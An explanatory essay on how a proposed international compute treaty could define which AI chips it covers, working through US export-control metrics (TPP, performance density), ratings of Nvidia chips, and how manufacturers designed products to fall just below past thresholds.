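# Performance thresholds for deciding which chips a compute treaty must cover

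## What a chip threshold does in a compute treaty

A compute treaty is a proposed kind of international agreement that would cap the amount of computation anyone may use to train an artificial intelligence (AI) system. Training happens on computer chips, so member states would have to declare their chips, keep track of them and allow inspections. Nobody wants to do this for every phone and laptop, so the treaty needs a rule for which chips to cover. The most obvious rule is a performance threshold, which covers only chips that compute at or above a certain speed.

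No compute treaty exists, but US export rules already sort chips by performance, researchers have drafted a handful of agreements, and drafters of arms control treaties have long had to define the weapons they count.

The United States and China have reached agreements on AI in recent months, but these fall far short of a cap on training. *China and the US agree* (ABC News, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the two countries agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. In November, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military AI decisions, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). The American public might welcome a cap on training, since *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) quotes an Associated Press-NORC poll in which 64% thought AI was developing too fast.

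### Why the proposals control chips

Training an AI system means repeatedly adjusting billions of internal numbers until the system's outputs improve. Every adjustment takes arithmetic, and developers have found that more arithmetic tends to produce a more capable system. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed the proposals for international agreements since 2023 and found that most would regulate any system whose training takes more than a set amount of computation.

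A compute treaty uses computation as a proxy for danger because computation can be counted. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) write in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), that they would rather limit what a trained system can do, but that nobody can confidently predict this before training. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) add in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* that tests for dangerous abilities cannot catch dangers nobody has thought to test for.

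In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) call training compute a highly imperfect proxy for danger, because danger can also come from training a finished system further or simply from running it. The compute needed to reach a given level of ability has also been falling by roughly a factor of three each year. A chip threshold has both weaknesses, and careful drafting will not remove them.

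Inspectors can examine the machines that ran a computation, but the finished computation itself leaves little to examine. Developers train leading AI systems on accelerators, which are chips designed for the parallel arithmetic of AI, such as Nvidia's data-centre graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's TPUs. A big project needs many of them. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) use "large-scale" to mean thousands of AI chips running for several months.

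Very few companies can make these chips. According to Scher and colleagues, Nvidia designs the vast majority and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates around 90% of the most advanced logic chips. The Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out that only three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) produce the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor. China's emerging domestic supply chain complicates the monitoring of production, but Scher and colleagues still judge it quite feasible. This is what Scholefield and colleagues have in mind when they repeat an older description of compute as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", meaning that inspectors can find it, states can withhold it, and anyone can count it.

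Scher and Thiergart argue against relying on building inspections and prefer to track each chip from the factory onward. A cluster of 5,000 Nvidia H100s draws about 6 megawatts, as much as some 5,500 American homes, and hundreds of ordinary data centres already have more power than that. Most data centres do no AI work, and some run classified government networks that states would be reluctant to open to foreigners. Developers are also learning to train one system across several distant sites, so a state could split a forbidden project among buildings that each look harmless.

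### FLOP, precision and the H100

Computational work is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on decimal numbers. The size of a training run is its total FLOP. The speed of a chip is the number of FLOP it performs each second, written FLOP/s. Some authors write the speed as FLOPS, with a capital S, which is easy to confuse with FLOP, the amount of work.

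A chip's speed depends on precision, or how many bits it uses to store each number. FP16 uses 16 bits and FP8 uses 8. FP8 is less precise, but an H100 performs about twice as many FP8 operations per second as FP16 ones. A limit in FLOP must therefore also specify the format. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) counts 32-bit operations. Scher and colleagues use either the FP16 equivalent or the raw number of operations, whichever is higher, so a developer cannot lower a run's count by switching formats.

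Much of this literature uses the H100 as a unit of computing performance. One H100-equivalent is 989 trillion FP16 FLOP/s. US export controls rate chips by total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies speed by bit length. The H100 has a TPP of 15,824.

No chip runs at its peak speed throughout a real training run. It waits for data from memory and from other chips, and the share of the peak that it actually achieves is its utilisation. With that, the length of a run follows from one division:

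time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × peak FLOP/s × utilisation)

An H100 peaks at about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in FP8. At 50% utilisation, 16 of them deliver 16 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5, or roughly 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Scher and colleagues describe these settings as realistic but optimistic. The 16 chips would take 7.3 days to complete a run of 10²² FLOP and two years to complete one of 10²⁴ FLOP. For scale, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Ten thousand H100s with the same settings would complete the 10²⁴ FLOP run in about 28 hours, which is why it matters how many chips are kept together.

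### The cap, the cluster and the chip

A treaty of this kind needs limits at three levels, and discussions of "the compute threshold" often run them together.

The *training cap* is the limit on the total FLOP that may go into training one AI model. The treaty's purpose is to impose this cap, and the other limits exist only to make it enforceable. The *cluster threshold* is the combined performance at which a group of chips falls under the treaty, regardless of each chip's own rating. The *coverage threshold* is the performance at which a single chip falls under the treaty. The example values below come from Scher and colleagues.

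| Limit | Applies to | Unit | Example value | Effect of crossing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training cap | One training run | FLOP | 10²⁴ | The run is illegal |
| Cluster threshold | A group of chips | H100-equivalents | More than 16 | The group must sit in a declared, monitored facility |
| Coverage threshold | One chip | FLOP/s or TPP | None given | The chip must go on the register, wherever it is |

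The division above shows how the cluster threshold protects the cap. Inspectors cannot watch every small group of chips, so the drafters looked for a group too small to do much harm. Sixteen H100s would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, which Scher and colleagues consider impractical enough to leave such groups unmonitored. Larger groups must be kept where inspectors can monitor their use.

A threshold has to fit the training cap it is meant to protect. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10²⁰ FLOP/s for a cluster and 10²⁵ FLOP for a training run as figures that regulatory proposals often cite. They do not offer these as a matched pair, and the two would not work as one. A cluster at 10²⁰ FLOP/s, or about 100,000 H100s, would pass 10²⁵ FLOP in a little over two days at half utilisation. The cluster figure might work as a trigger for extra scrutiny of giant facilities, but it would not protect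 the cap if smaller clusters went unmonitored, because one just below the limit could pass the cap almost as quickly.

The coverage threshold applies one step earlier. Building a cluster requires buying chips and bringing them together, and to notice this, authorities need to know which sales and shipments to follow. Koopmanschap and Barten write that an agreement with a compute threshold must also specify which chip types to track. Their analysis covers AI accelerators and excludes consumer GPUs and ordinary processors, but it leaves open whether those could also be used to violate the agreement.

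A treaty that limits clusters by combined speed still needs to define a relevant chip if it also regulates chips outside clusters. Scher and colleagues rely mainly on combined speed because they see no clear line between AI chips and other chips, but their draft also calls for monitoring the factories that make AI chips and controlling the chips' sale and export. Those rules cover chips that are not yet part of any cluster, so a customs officer inspecting a crate of processors, for example, could not use a cluster threshold to decide whether the rules apply.

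### Two ways to get the line wrong

If the drafters set the coverage threshold too high, hardware that could break the cap will not have to be declared. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its draft agreement, the H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. Even if a gaming machine has only a tenth of an H100's capacity, 3,000 of them equal 300 H100s. If they worked together as efficiently as chips in a data centre, they would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 39 days.

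Gaming GPUs would not work together that smoothly, because the links between them are slow and each has little memory. How reassuring this is depends on who is cheating. Scher and Thiergart consider a state willing to spend billions of dollars, and they warn against assuming that a government could not do something just because companies avoid it as more expensive. They note that cryptocurrency miners already pool their hardware, and that pooling gaming GPUs for training in a similar way would pose major problems for verification. They also expect that whistleblowers or intelligence agencies would probably notice anyone gathering consumer chips on that scale. That seems right for a large open market, but less certain for a government that buys through its own agencies and can silence its staff.

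A threshold set too low covers hardware that could not break the cap in any realistic quantity, and burdens its owners. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that monitoring can intrude on privacy when it reaches home computers and on security when it reaches military ones. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites Puri's warning that lowering compute thresholds far enough to block attacks from miniature AI systems would significantly disrupt harmless academic and business work. MIRI chose its numbers to prevent the training of superintelligence while leaving out most household and personal use. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hobbyists rarely own that many.

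Scher and Thiergart expect the risk from dangerous AI to outweigh the cost of monitoring in most cases, which is a reason to err on the side of a low threshold. But a very low threshold can also cause inspectors to miss violations, because their time is limited and each harmless chip on the register takes some of it. Small facilities are also harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a facility of 100 H100-equivalents fits inside a 12-metre container and has no cooling equipment that would reveal it from outside. If nobody can locate the hardware a rule covers, the rule binds only the people who would have declared it anyway.

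The right threshold also changes over time. On the trend that Scher and Thiergart cite, a system that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have taken only about 1,000 two years later. If the drafters lower the cap to keep pace but leave the chip definition unchanged, a threshold that was about right at signing will become too high.

### A definition nobody has written yet

The draft treaties give little space to the chip definition, though much depends on it. Miotti defines "advanced hardware" as powerful chips that can be used to build AI systems above a certain danger level, and requires states to report "large concentrations" of it, but gives no figure for either. Almost any modern chip would qualify if the buyer had enough of them and enough time, so two governments acting in good faith could draw up very different lists. Scher and colleagues describe AI chips in general terms and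 leave the precise definition to an annex that has not been written. Drafts usually postpone the hardware definition in this way and set numbers for training instead. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, four cap training, at levels from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, while the other four concentrate on verification methods and leave the training cap open as well.

There has been little pressure to finish the annex. The published version of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and Barnett, 2026) still states that the political will for such an agreement does not exist. But a government that changed its mind would need the annex almost immediately, because the draft gives states only 120 days to find their clusters and move them into declared facilities.

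Scher and Thiergart come closest to addressing the problem, in an appendix passage on the difficulty of defining AI chips. For simplicity, they adopt the criteria in US export controls, which look at a chip's total performance, its performance density (roughly, performance per square millimetre of silicon) and whether the seller markets it for data centres. They note that the US government had already revised these criteria once, after the first version proved hard to keep robust as chips and AI development changed. They also caution that frontier AI may not always depend on specialised hardware. They leave a full analysis of which chips should count to future work, because the answer depends on technical advances that are hard to foresee.

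## Calculating total processing performance and performance density

The export criteria that Scher and Thiergart borrowed come from one entry on the US control list, 3A090. The entry has had its present form since October 2023. One commenter had complained that only a few experts could follow the first version. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, disagreed but simplified the calculations.

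Anyone with a chip's data sheet can calculate its total processing performance (TPP). Calculating its performance density also requires the die area, which manufacturers do not always publish.

### Total processing performance

The full text of 3A090 appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), with this formula:

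TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, summed over all processing units on the chip

"Mac" stands for multiply-accumulate, an operation that multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third. Neural networks consist largely of long chains of these operations. MacTOPS is how many trillions of them the chip could complete each second at its theoretical peak. The factor of 2 follows an industry convention of counting the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. The speed on a data sheet usually includes this factor already, so doubling it again gives a rating twice as high as it should be.

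Bit length means the length of the longer of the two numbers the chip multiplies. The format of the running total does not affect it. Many AI chips multiply 16-bit numbers and add up the products in 32 bits, and these operations count as 16-bit.

A chip's peak speed can be calculated from its number of circuits and its clock speed. The A100, the data-centre GPU that preceded the H100, has 108 processing blocks, each of which completes 1,024 FP16 multiply-accumulates per clock tick (Nvidia, 2020). At 1.41 billion ticks per second, that makes about 156 trillion multiply-accumulates per second, so the TPP is 2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992. Nvidia's published FP16 speed of 312 trillion operations per second already includes the factor of 2, so 312 × 16 gives the same answer.

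Multiplying by bit length stops the rating from depending on the choice of number format. Halving the bits usually doubles the speed, and in the formula the two changes cancel out. The A100 shows this almost perfectly:

| Format on the A100 | Trillion operations per second | Bit length | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 19.5 | 64 | 1,248 |
| TF32 | 156 | 32 | 4,992 |
| FP16 | 312 | 16 | 4,992 |
| INT8 | 624 | 8 | 4,992 |
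| INT4 | 1,248 | 4 | 4,992 |
| Binary | 4,992 | 1 | 4,992 |

A limit on raw operations per second would have to rate the A100 at 156 trillion or 4,992 trillion, depending on the format. Multiplying by bit length usually cancels this difference, but only because of how chips tend to be designed, and there are exceptions. The A100's predecessor, the V100, scores 2,000 in FP16 (125 × 16) but only 496 in INT8 (62 × 8), because it has no fast circuits for 8-bit integers. Under 3A090 the highest score counts, so a manufacturer cannot choose a format that gives a lower one.

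Summing over processing units prevents a designer from putting several modest processors on one chip and rating each separately. But the entry does not define a processing unit, so it is not entirely clear whether different kinds of cores should be added together. The A100 has Tensor Cores, which do matrix arithmetic at the speeds in the table, and ordinary cores that reach 78 trillion FP16 operations per second. Adding the two would give a TPP of 6,240. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, describes a simpler method, which is to calculate the score in every format and take the highest. This gives the usual 4,992. The A100 exceeds the main threshold of 4,800 either way, but a chip rated at 4,000 by CSET's method might also exceed it if its cores were added together, so a treaty should specify which method applies.

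### Dense and sparse speeds

Many data sheets list two speeds for the same format. The higher one assumes sparsity, where many of the network's numbers are zero and the chip can skip them. On the A100, a developer can double the speed by arranging the network so that two of every four values are zero. Nvidia's engineers found that trained networks lose almost no accuracy this way, but using sparsity to speed up training without losing accuracy was still a research problem when the A100 came out.

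Only the dense speed, without the sparsity shortcut, counts towards TPP. This choice also suits a treaty about training. Nvidia's A100 data sheet prints 312 and 624 teraflops side by side for FP16, and only an asterisk marks the higher figure as sparse. Using 624 would double the TPP to 9,984.

The mistake is easier to make when a source omits the asterisk that marks sparse figures. GfxSpeak's *Feel the love for Nvidia’s latest GPUs* lists the RTX 4090, a gaming GPU, at 661 trillion operations per second in FP16 and 1,321 trillion in FP8, and does not mention sparsity. At face value, the chip's TPP would be 661 × 16 = 10,576. But Wccftech's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 4090* gives 660.6 trillion without sparsity and 1,321.2 trillion with it. The FP8 figure of 1,321 must therefore be the sparse one, which makes the dense FP8 speed 660.6 trillion and the TPP 660.6 × 8 = 5,285. The same number appears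 as GfxSpeak's FP16 speed because the chip runs FP16 with sparsity as fast as FP8 without it.

### Performance density

The second metric is a division:

performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in mm²

A die is the piece of silicon that carries a chip's circuits. The applicable area is the total area of all logic dies made with a process that uses non-planar transistors, which stand up from the surface of the silicon instead of lying flat in it. CSET explains that this usually means processes of 16 nanometres and below. The A100 has a total processing performance of 4,992 and an applicable area of 826 square millimetres, so its performance density is 4,992 ÷ 826 = 6.04.

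CSET reports that Thea Rozman Kendler, then an assistant secretary of commerce, clarified at a November 2023 briefing which parts of a chip count toward its area. The area includes the whole logic die, with its caches (the small, fast memories next to the arithmetic circuits), but excludes separate stacks of memory in the same package. If it included them, a manufacturer could lower a chip's performance density just by adding memory.

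Circuits that the manufacturer has disabled still take up die area, so they lower a chip's performance density. The H100's die has room for 144 processing blocks, but the two versions that Nvidia (2022) announced use 132 and 114 of them. At the preliminary speeds Nvidia gave at launch, the 132-block version has a TPP of 16,000 and the 114-block version has a TPP of 12,800. Both use the same 814 mm² die, so their densities are 19.7 and 15.7. An inspector therefore has to identify the product, not just the die, to know its density.

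Performance density is undefined for a chip made entirely with flat transistors, because its applicable area is zero. Presumably only a test of TPP alone can apply to such a chip. Few of these chips are fast enough for this to matter, but a treaty could easily fix the definition.

### The tests in 3A090

The entry combines the two metrics in four tests. A chip falls under paragraph a or b if it meets any test in that paragraph:

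| Test | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| a.1 | 4,800 or more | Any |
| a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| b.1 | 2,400 or more, but less than 4,800 | 1.6 or more, but less than 5.92 |
| b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 or more, but less than 5.92 |

Paragraph a is the stricter category, and paragraph b covers somewhat less advanced chips under lighter licensing rules. The tests apply to GPUs, TPUs, reprogrammable chips and custom processors, so a company cannot avoid them by relabeling its product.

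CSET treats density as a rough proxy for how advanced a chip is. Officials seem to have wanted to lower the TPP threshold to 1,600 without catching discontinued data-centre chips. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 2,000 meets a.2 if its silicon area is up to about 338 mm², b.2 if the area is between that and 625 mm², and none of the tests if it is larger. Chips with the same computing power can therefore face strict controls or no controls, depending on how much silicon they use.

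Chips that their makers neither designed nor marketed for data centres are exempt from both paragraphs unless their TPP is at least 4,800. According to CSET, officials and lawyers judge whether a chip was designed or marketed for data centres by looking for data-centre features, such as a high-bandwidth connection socket, and by reading the manufacturer's marketing. Because this is a judgement rather than a measurement, two people could disagree about the same chip.

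The two categories also overlap slightly, because test b.1 stops at a TPP of 4,800 but b.2 has no upper limit on TPP. A chip with a TPP of 6,000 and a density of 4 therefore meets both a.1 and b.2. A treaty that gives the two categories different duties would need to specify which applies to such a chip.

### Ratings for nine chips

All nine chips below are Nvidia products, and all the speeds are dense.

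| Chip | Trillion operations per second × bit length | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Density | Tests met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 125 × 16 | 2,000 | 815 | 2.5 | None |
| A100 | 312 × 16 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | a.1 and a.2 |
| H100 | 989 × 16 | 15,824 | 814 | 19.4 | a.1 and a.2 |
| H200 | 989 × 16 | 15,824 | 814 | 19.4 | a.1 and a.2 |
| B200 | 2,250 × 16 | 36,000 | Unpublished | At least 21 | a.1 and a.2 |
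| L4 | 121 × 16 | 1,936 | About 295 | 6.6 | a.2 |
| H20 | 148 × 16 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | None |
| RTX 4090 | 660.6 × 8 | 5,285 | 608 | 8.7 | a.1 and a.2 |
| RTX 4080 (16 GB) | 390.5 × 8 | 3,124 | About 380 | 8.2 | Exempt; otherwise a.2 |

The A100 exceeds the thresholds in paragraph a by only 4% on TPP and 2% on performance density. The H100 exceeds three times the threshold on both measures, so no plausible dispute over its data sheet would change the result.

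The L4 is a small data-centre card, slightly slower than the V100, but its die has little more than a third of the area. Its higher performance density puts it in the strict category, while the V100 is exempt. The L4's classification does not depend on a precise measurement of its die, because the area would have to exceed 327 mm² before the density dropped below 5.92.

The H20, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market, uses an H100-size die with much of its arithmetic capacity removed. Its TPP is 1.3% below the b.1 minimum, and its density of 2.9 is below the b.2 minimum. Using its sparse speed by mistake would give a TPP of 4,736 and a density of 5.8, which would put the chip in paragraph b.

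The RTX 4080 meets the thresholds in a.2 but is exempt from both paragraphs because it is a gaming product with a TPP below 4,800. The RTX 4090 is also a gaming product, but its TPP exceeds 4,800, so paragraph a still covers it. CSET notes that exporters can still use a lighter procedure for the RTX 4090: in 2023, a shipment to China needed an expedited licence, while one to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Vietnam needed no licence.

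US officials were still using TPP in 2026. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) agreed to consider some exports to China case by case if the chip's TPP was below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth was below a separate limit. It named as an example the H200, which has more and faster memory than the H100 but the same arithmetic speed and therefore the same TPP. The B200's TPP of 36,000 is well above the TPP limit.

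### Packages with several dies

Designers increasingly build processors from several dies in one package, and the B200 has two. Rating each die separately would let a company split a powerful chip into dies that each fall below the threshold. CSET explains that exporters must instead calculate both metrics at the highest level of integration, up to and including a circuit board. They add up the TPP of all the dies, then divide it by the total applicable area to get performance density.

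Combining identical dies raises TPP but does not change density. For example, a 300 mm² die with a TPP of 1,500 has a density of 5.0, but it meets no test because its TPP is below 1,600. Two such dies in a package have a TPP of 3,000 and an area of 600 mm², so the package meets b.1 and b.2. Four have a TPP of 6,000 and meet a.1, even if they are in separate packages on one board.

A rule can also add up TPP across many chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary of a rule from November 2026, describes a licence requirement for chips destined for data centres that provide more than 12,000,000 TPP in total, or about 758 H100s, to companies based in China or certain other countries. The changes the firm lists do not alter the formulas or thresholds for a single chip.

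### Working without a complete data sheet

Die area is the figure most often missing. CSET analysed more than 100 chips and could not calculate the performance density of some because it could not find their die areas. A table of Nvidia's data-centre chips in Wccftech's *NVIDIA Hopper H100 With 4th Gen Tensor Core Is Twice As Fast* lists the B200's die area as "TBD".

An upper bound on die area is sometimes enough, because it gives a lower bound on performance density. The lithography machines that print these chips can expose at most 26 by 33 millimetres at a time, or 858 mm². The B200's two dies can therefore cover at most 1,716 mm², so its TPP of 36,000 implies a density of at least 36,000 ÷ 1,716, or about 21. Area affects coverage only for chips with a TPP below 4,800, where density alone can decide the result.

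The speed can also be uncertain. Nvidia's launch estimate for the H100 was 1,000 trillion FP16 operations per second, against 989 trillion in the final product. That 1% difference doesn't matter for the H100, but the H20 is only slightly more than 1% from the b.1 threshold. Under 3A090, the rating is based on the highest speed the manufacturer claims in its own literature. This is convenient when the manufacturer has published honest figures, but a treaty would also need laboratory checks.

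A factory making another company's design may have no data sheet. CSET points out that chip factories lack the technology to screen incoming design files for TPP and performance density, so they rely mainly on what the customer tells them. A die's rating can also fall after it leaves the factory, because manufacturers often reduce a chip's performance during testing and packaging.

The Bureau of Industry and Security responded by adding a cruder test. Under its 2025 text, a factory that exports a logic chip made on a 16/14-nanometre or finer process must presume that the chip falls under paragraph a and is meant for data centres. An approved chip designer can rebut this presumption by attesting to the two ratings. Otherwise, the factory or an approved packaging company can attest that the finished package contains fewer than 30 billion transistors. The factory estimates the count by multiplying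 the area of each die by the number of transistors its process can fit into a square millimetre. This tends to overstate the count, so errors are more likely to restrict a chip than to exempt it. The V100, with 21.1 billion transistors, would pass, while the A100, with 54.2 billion, would not. In November 2026 the bureau limited these options for rebuttal for designers it has neither approved nor authorised, depending on where they or their parent companies are based.

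## Testing a threshold against chips designed to fall below it

Once a government publishes a threshold, chip designers can aim just below it. Since 2022, the United States has set and revised such thresholds for chips sold to China, and Nvidia has designed products to fall below them. Export controls differ from a treaty in important ways, but they are the best available evidence of how well a published coverage threshold works.

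### The interconnect test of 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) created entry 3A090 in October of that year. The entry covered a chip only if it met two conditions. Its processing performance had to be at least 4,800, measured on an early version of TPP. Its interconnect, the links that carry data to and from other chips, had to move at least 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s), counting both directions but excluding traffic to the chip's own working memory.

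There was some logic in this, because developers split a training run across many chips that constantly exchange results, so a chip with slow links is less useful in a big cluster. But the rule covered only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia could keep a chip outside the rule by failing just one. To bring the H100's TPP of 15,824 below 4,800, it would have had to lose 70% of the chip's arithmetic performance, whereas slowing the links reduced its performance far less.

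Nvidia therefore made the A800 and the H800 for China. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, 2026) describes them as basically identical to the A100 and H100 except for slower links and, on the H800, slower FP64 arithmetic, which matters for scientific simulation but very little for AI. The H800 had more than three times the threshold TPP and was still legal to sell. The bureau's entry also covered chips "programmable to have" the faster links, so a software limit that the buyer could remove would not have exempted a chip.

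The slower links were an inconvenience that buyers could work around. Del Sozzo notes that the Chinese developer DeepSeek reportedly used a few thousand H800s and compensated by changing how it divided work among them. DeepSeek-V3's training run was about three times the training cap in MIRI's draft treaty. If a treaty had used the 2022 definition, a developer could have broken that cap with chips that nobody had to declare.

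### Density and the H20

The correction took a year. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that some chips outside the first rule offered "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models. It removed the interconnect condition, which brought the A800 and H800 under the entry. (Its reply to one public comment states that it kept the condition, but the revised entry contains no such test.)

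Removing the condition would have left another way out, because a buyer could simply order more chips. Four chips with a TPP of 4,799 have more combined performance than an H100. The bureau added performance density to block this workaround. The density tests do not limit how many chips anyone can buy. They force the maker of a smaller data-centre chip to spread its computing power over a lot of silicon, which makes each unit of performance more expensive. The bands in 3A090 imply a minimum area for any data-centre chip that escapes:

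| TPP of the chip | Density must be below | Silicon area must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1,600 | No limit | No limit |
| 1,600 to just under 2,400 | 3.2 | 500 to 750 mm² |
| 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 | 1,500 to 3,000 mm² |
| 4,800 or more | Always covered | Always covered |

A single die cannot exceed 858 mm², so a one-die chip cannot reach the third row. The fastest uncovered data-centre chip a company can make from one large die therefore has a TPP just under 2,400.

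Nvidia built almost exactly that chip. The H20's TPP of 2,368 is just under 2,400, and its full-size die keeps its performance density below 3.2. Del Sozzo lists it with two smaller cards, the L20 and L2, as the fastest Nvidia products that exporters could still sell under these tests, and says Nvidia designed them mainly for export.

The density limit made the workaround more expensive, because matching one H100 takes seven H20s and about seven times as much silicon. But the workaround survives below a TPP of 1,600, down from 4,800, because chips there face no density limit, as the first row of the table shows. At the H100's density, a chip with a TPP of 1,599 would need only about 82 mm² of silicon, and ten of them would match an H100 with almost no extra silicon. In practice they would need somewhat more, since each chip needs its own connections. Linking so many small chips is an engineering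 nuisance, but the 2023 rule no longer includes any test of how good the links are.

### A licence requirement for one product

The next revisions did not change the H20's status under the thresholds. According to CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, the United States tightened its controls again in December 2024. Del Sozzo explains that the new limits apply to separate stacks of high-bandwidth memory that move more than 2 GB/s per square millimetre, but exempt memory already packaged with a processor. The H20 is sold with its memory attached, so the new limits did not affect it. A January 2025 rule on the worldwide spread of AI chips kept the same TPP and density tests.

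In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to send the H20 to China. The requirement also applied to other chips that matched the H20's memory or interconnect bandwidth, neither of which 3A090 measures. The bureau could do this without rewriting the entry because, since 2022, it has been able to notify an individual company that an export needs a licence if it sees an unacceptable risk that the goods will end up in uses such as a Chinese supercomputer.

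In July 2025 the government changed its mind and told Nvidia it would grant the licences. The H20's legal status had changed twice in about three months, although the chip and the published thresholds had stayed the same. A notice like this lets officials respond quickly to a product that clearly defeats the purpose of a rule. But it depends on a single government that can give orders to the manufacturer and withdraw them when its priorities change.

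### A line drawn around products already on sale

In December 2025 the US government agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, which is much faster than the H20, to approved customers in return for 25% of the revenue. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the new policy into the regulations in January. Officials had previously presumed that they would refuse a licence for China, but they now judge applications case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. Memory bandwidth is the speed at which a chip can read its own memory, which often limits how fast it can run a finished model.

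Del Sozzo compares the B300, the fastest chip available in the United States, with the fastest chip that Nvidia could export. The B300 has 23.6 times the TPP of the H20 and 3.54 times that of the H200, which replaced the H20 as the best exportable chip. The 2022 rule would also have left a 3.54-fold gap, because the H800 and the H200 both have the H100's TPP. These comparisons assume that buyers obey the controls and that no other country sells equivalent chips.

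The 2026 rule sets its limits above existing products and names two that qualify, the H200 and AMD's MI325X. The H200 is about 25% below the TPP limit, which would normally leave room for a faster chip designed for the Chinese market. Two conditions make this difficult. The chip must already have been on sale in the United States when the bureau published the rule, so a new design does not qualify. Shipments of a product to China and Macau also cannot exceed half the number shipped to American customers. A chip made only for China would have no American customers, so its quota would be zero. The exporter must also explain any changes to the model's specifications since its launch, and an independent laboratory must test samples from every shipment.

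These are the first conditions in this history that directly target chips designed to fall below a threshold. They have been in force for less than a year, and sales have depended at least as much on politics as on their wording. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who say that the official overseeing the bureau pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H100 and H200 family to China in its third quarter, then stopped shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). The bureau's latest rule, from November 2026, deals with Chinese companies that rent chips abroad and does not change the tests for a single chip.

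### How the lines failed

Manufacturers first got around the 2022 rule by reducing interconnect speed, which they could do cheaply. A chip with a slow enough interconnect was exempt, however fast the chip was. When a chip has to meet every condition to be covered, each added condition gives designers another way to avoid the rule, even if it makes the definition look more precise. Designers have less room when meeting any one condition is enough, because they have to stay below all of the thresholds. The 2023 rule covers any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, regardless of its interconnect speed or die area.

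A treaty should therefore have at least one test that is enough by itself to cover a chip and that measures something a developer cannot give up without losing the ability to train. TPP comes closer to this than interconnect speed does, but it still leaves room for clever design. In *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions*, Ning and Wentzlaff (2025) searched for the best designs that comply with US limits on TPP, density and device bandwidth. Their best designs beat a restricted chip by 4% at processing a prompt and by 27% at generating the reply. A chip below a threshold can therefore outperform one above it at running a model, though the study does not show that a compliant chip could train one equally well.

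Designers also build chips that perform almost as well as a rule allows. The H20 is 1.3% below the TPP limit, about as close as anyone could go without risking a dispute over measurement. Drafters would therefore do better to test a proposed threshold against the best chip that a competent team could make just below it, and to assume that this chip will be on sale within a year or two. A list of today's chips may show a comfortable gap between the harmless products and the dangerous ones, but that gap exists partly because nobody has yet had a reason to build anything in it.

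Regulators also take time to respond. About a year passed between the 2022 rule and the 2023 rule that covered the A800 and H800, and another 18 months passed before the H20 required a licence. A correction that applies only to new exports does not recover the chips sold in the meantime.

Advance notice creates a similar problem. Companies asked for longer to prepare for the 2022 rule, and the bureau replied that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile parts for supercomputers. It set a 30-day delay for most of the 2023 rule. The November 2026 rule allows more time in some cases. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that shipments already on their way have until 21 December to arrive, and that cloud companies have 90 days to get a licence or cut off access. Under MIRI's draft treaty, a state planning to cheat could spend the 120-day declaration period buying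 chips just below the threshold.

Moving quickly leaves mistakes for outsiders to find. The bureau received 43 relevant comments on the 2022 rule, several of them about the arithmetic. One commenter pointed out that the rule counted "operations" without adequately defining them. The 2022 text also took bit length from the longest input or output of an operation. Since the A100 adds up its 16-bit products in 32 bits, a literal reader could have rated it at 312 × 32 = 9,984 instead of 4,992. The 2023 version removed this ambiguity. Treaty negotiators could find such mistakes by having engineers privately look for flaws in the definition before the treaty is signed, when they are still easy to fix.

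### Whether the 2023 definition worked

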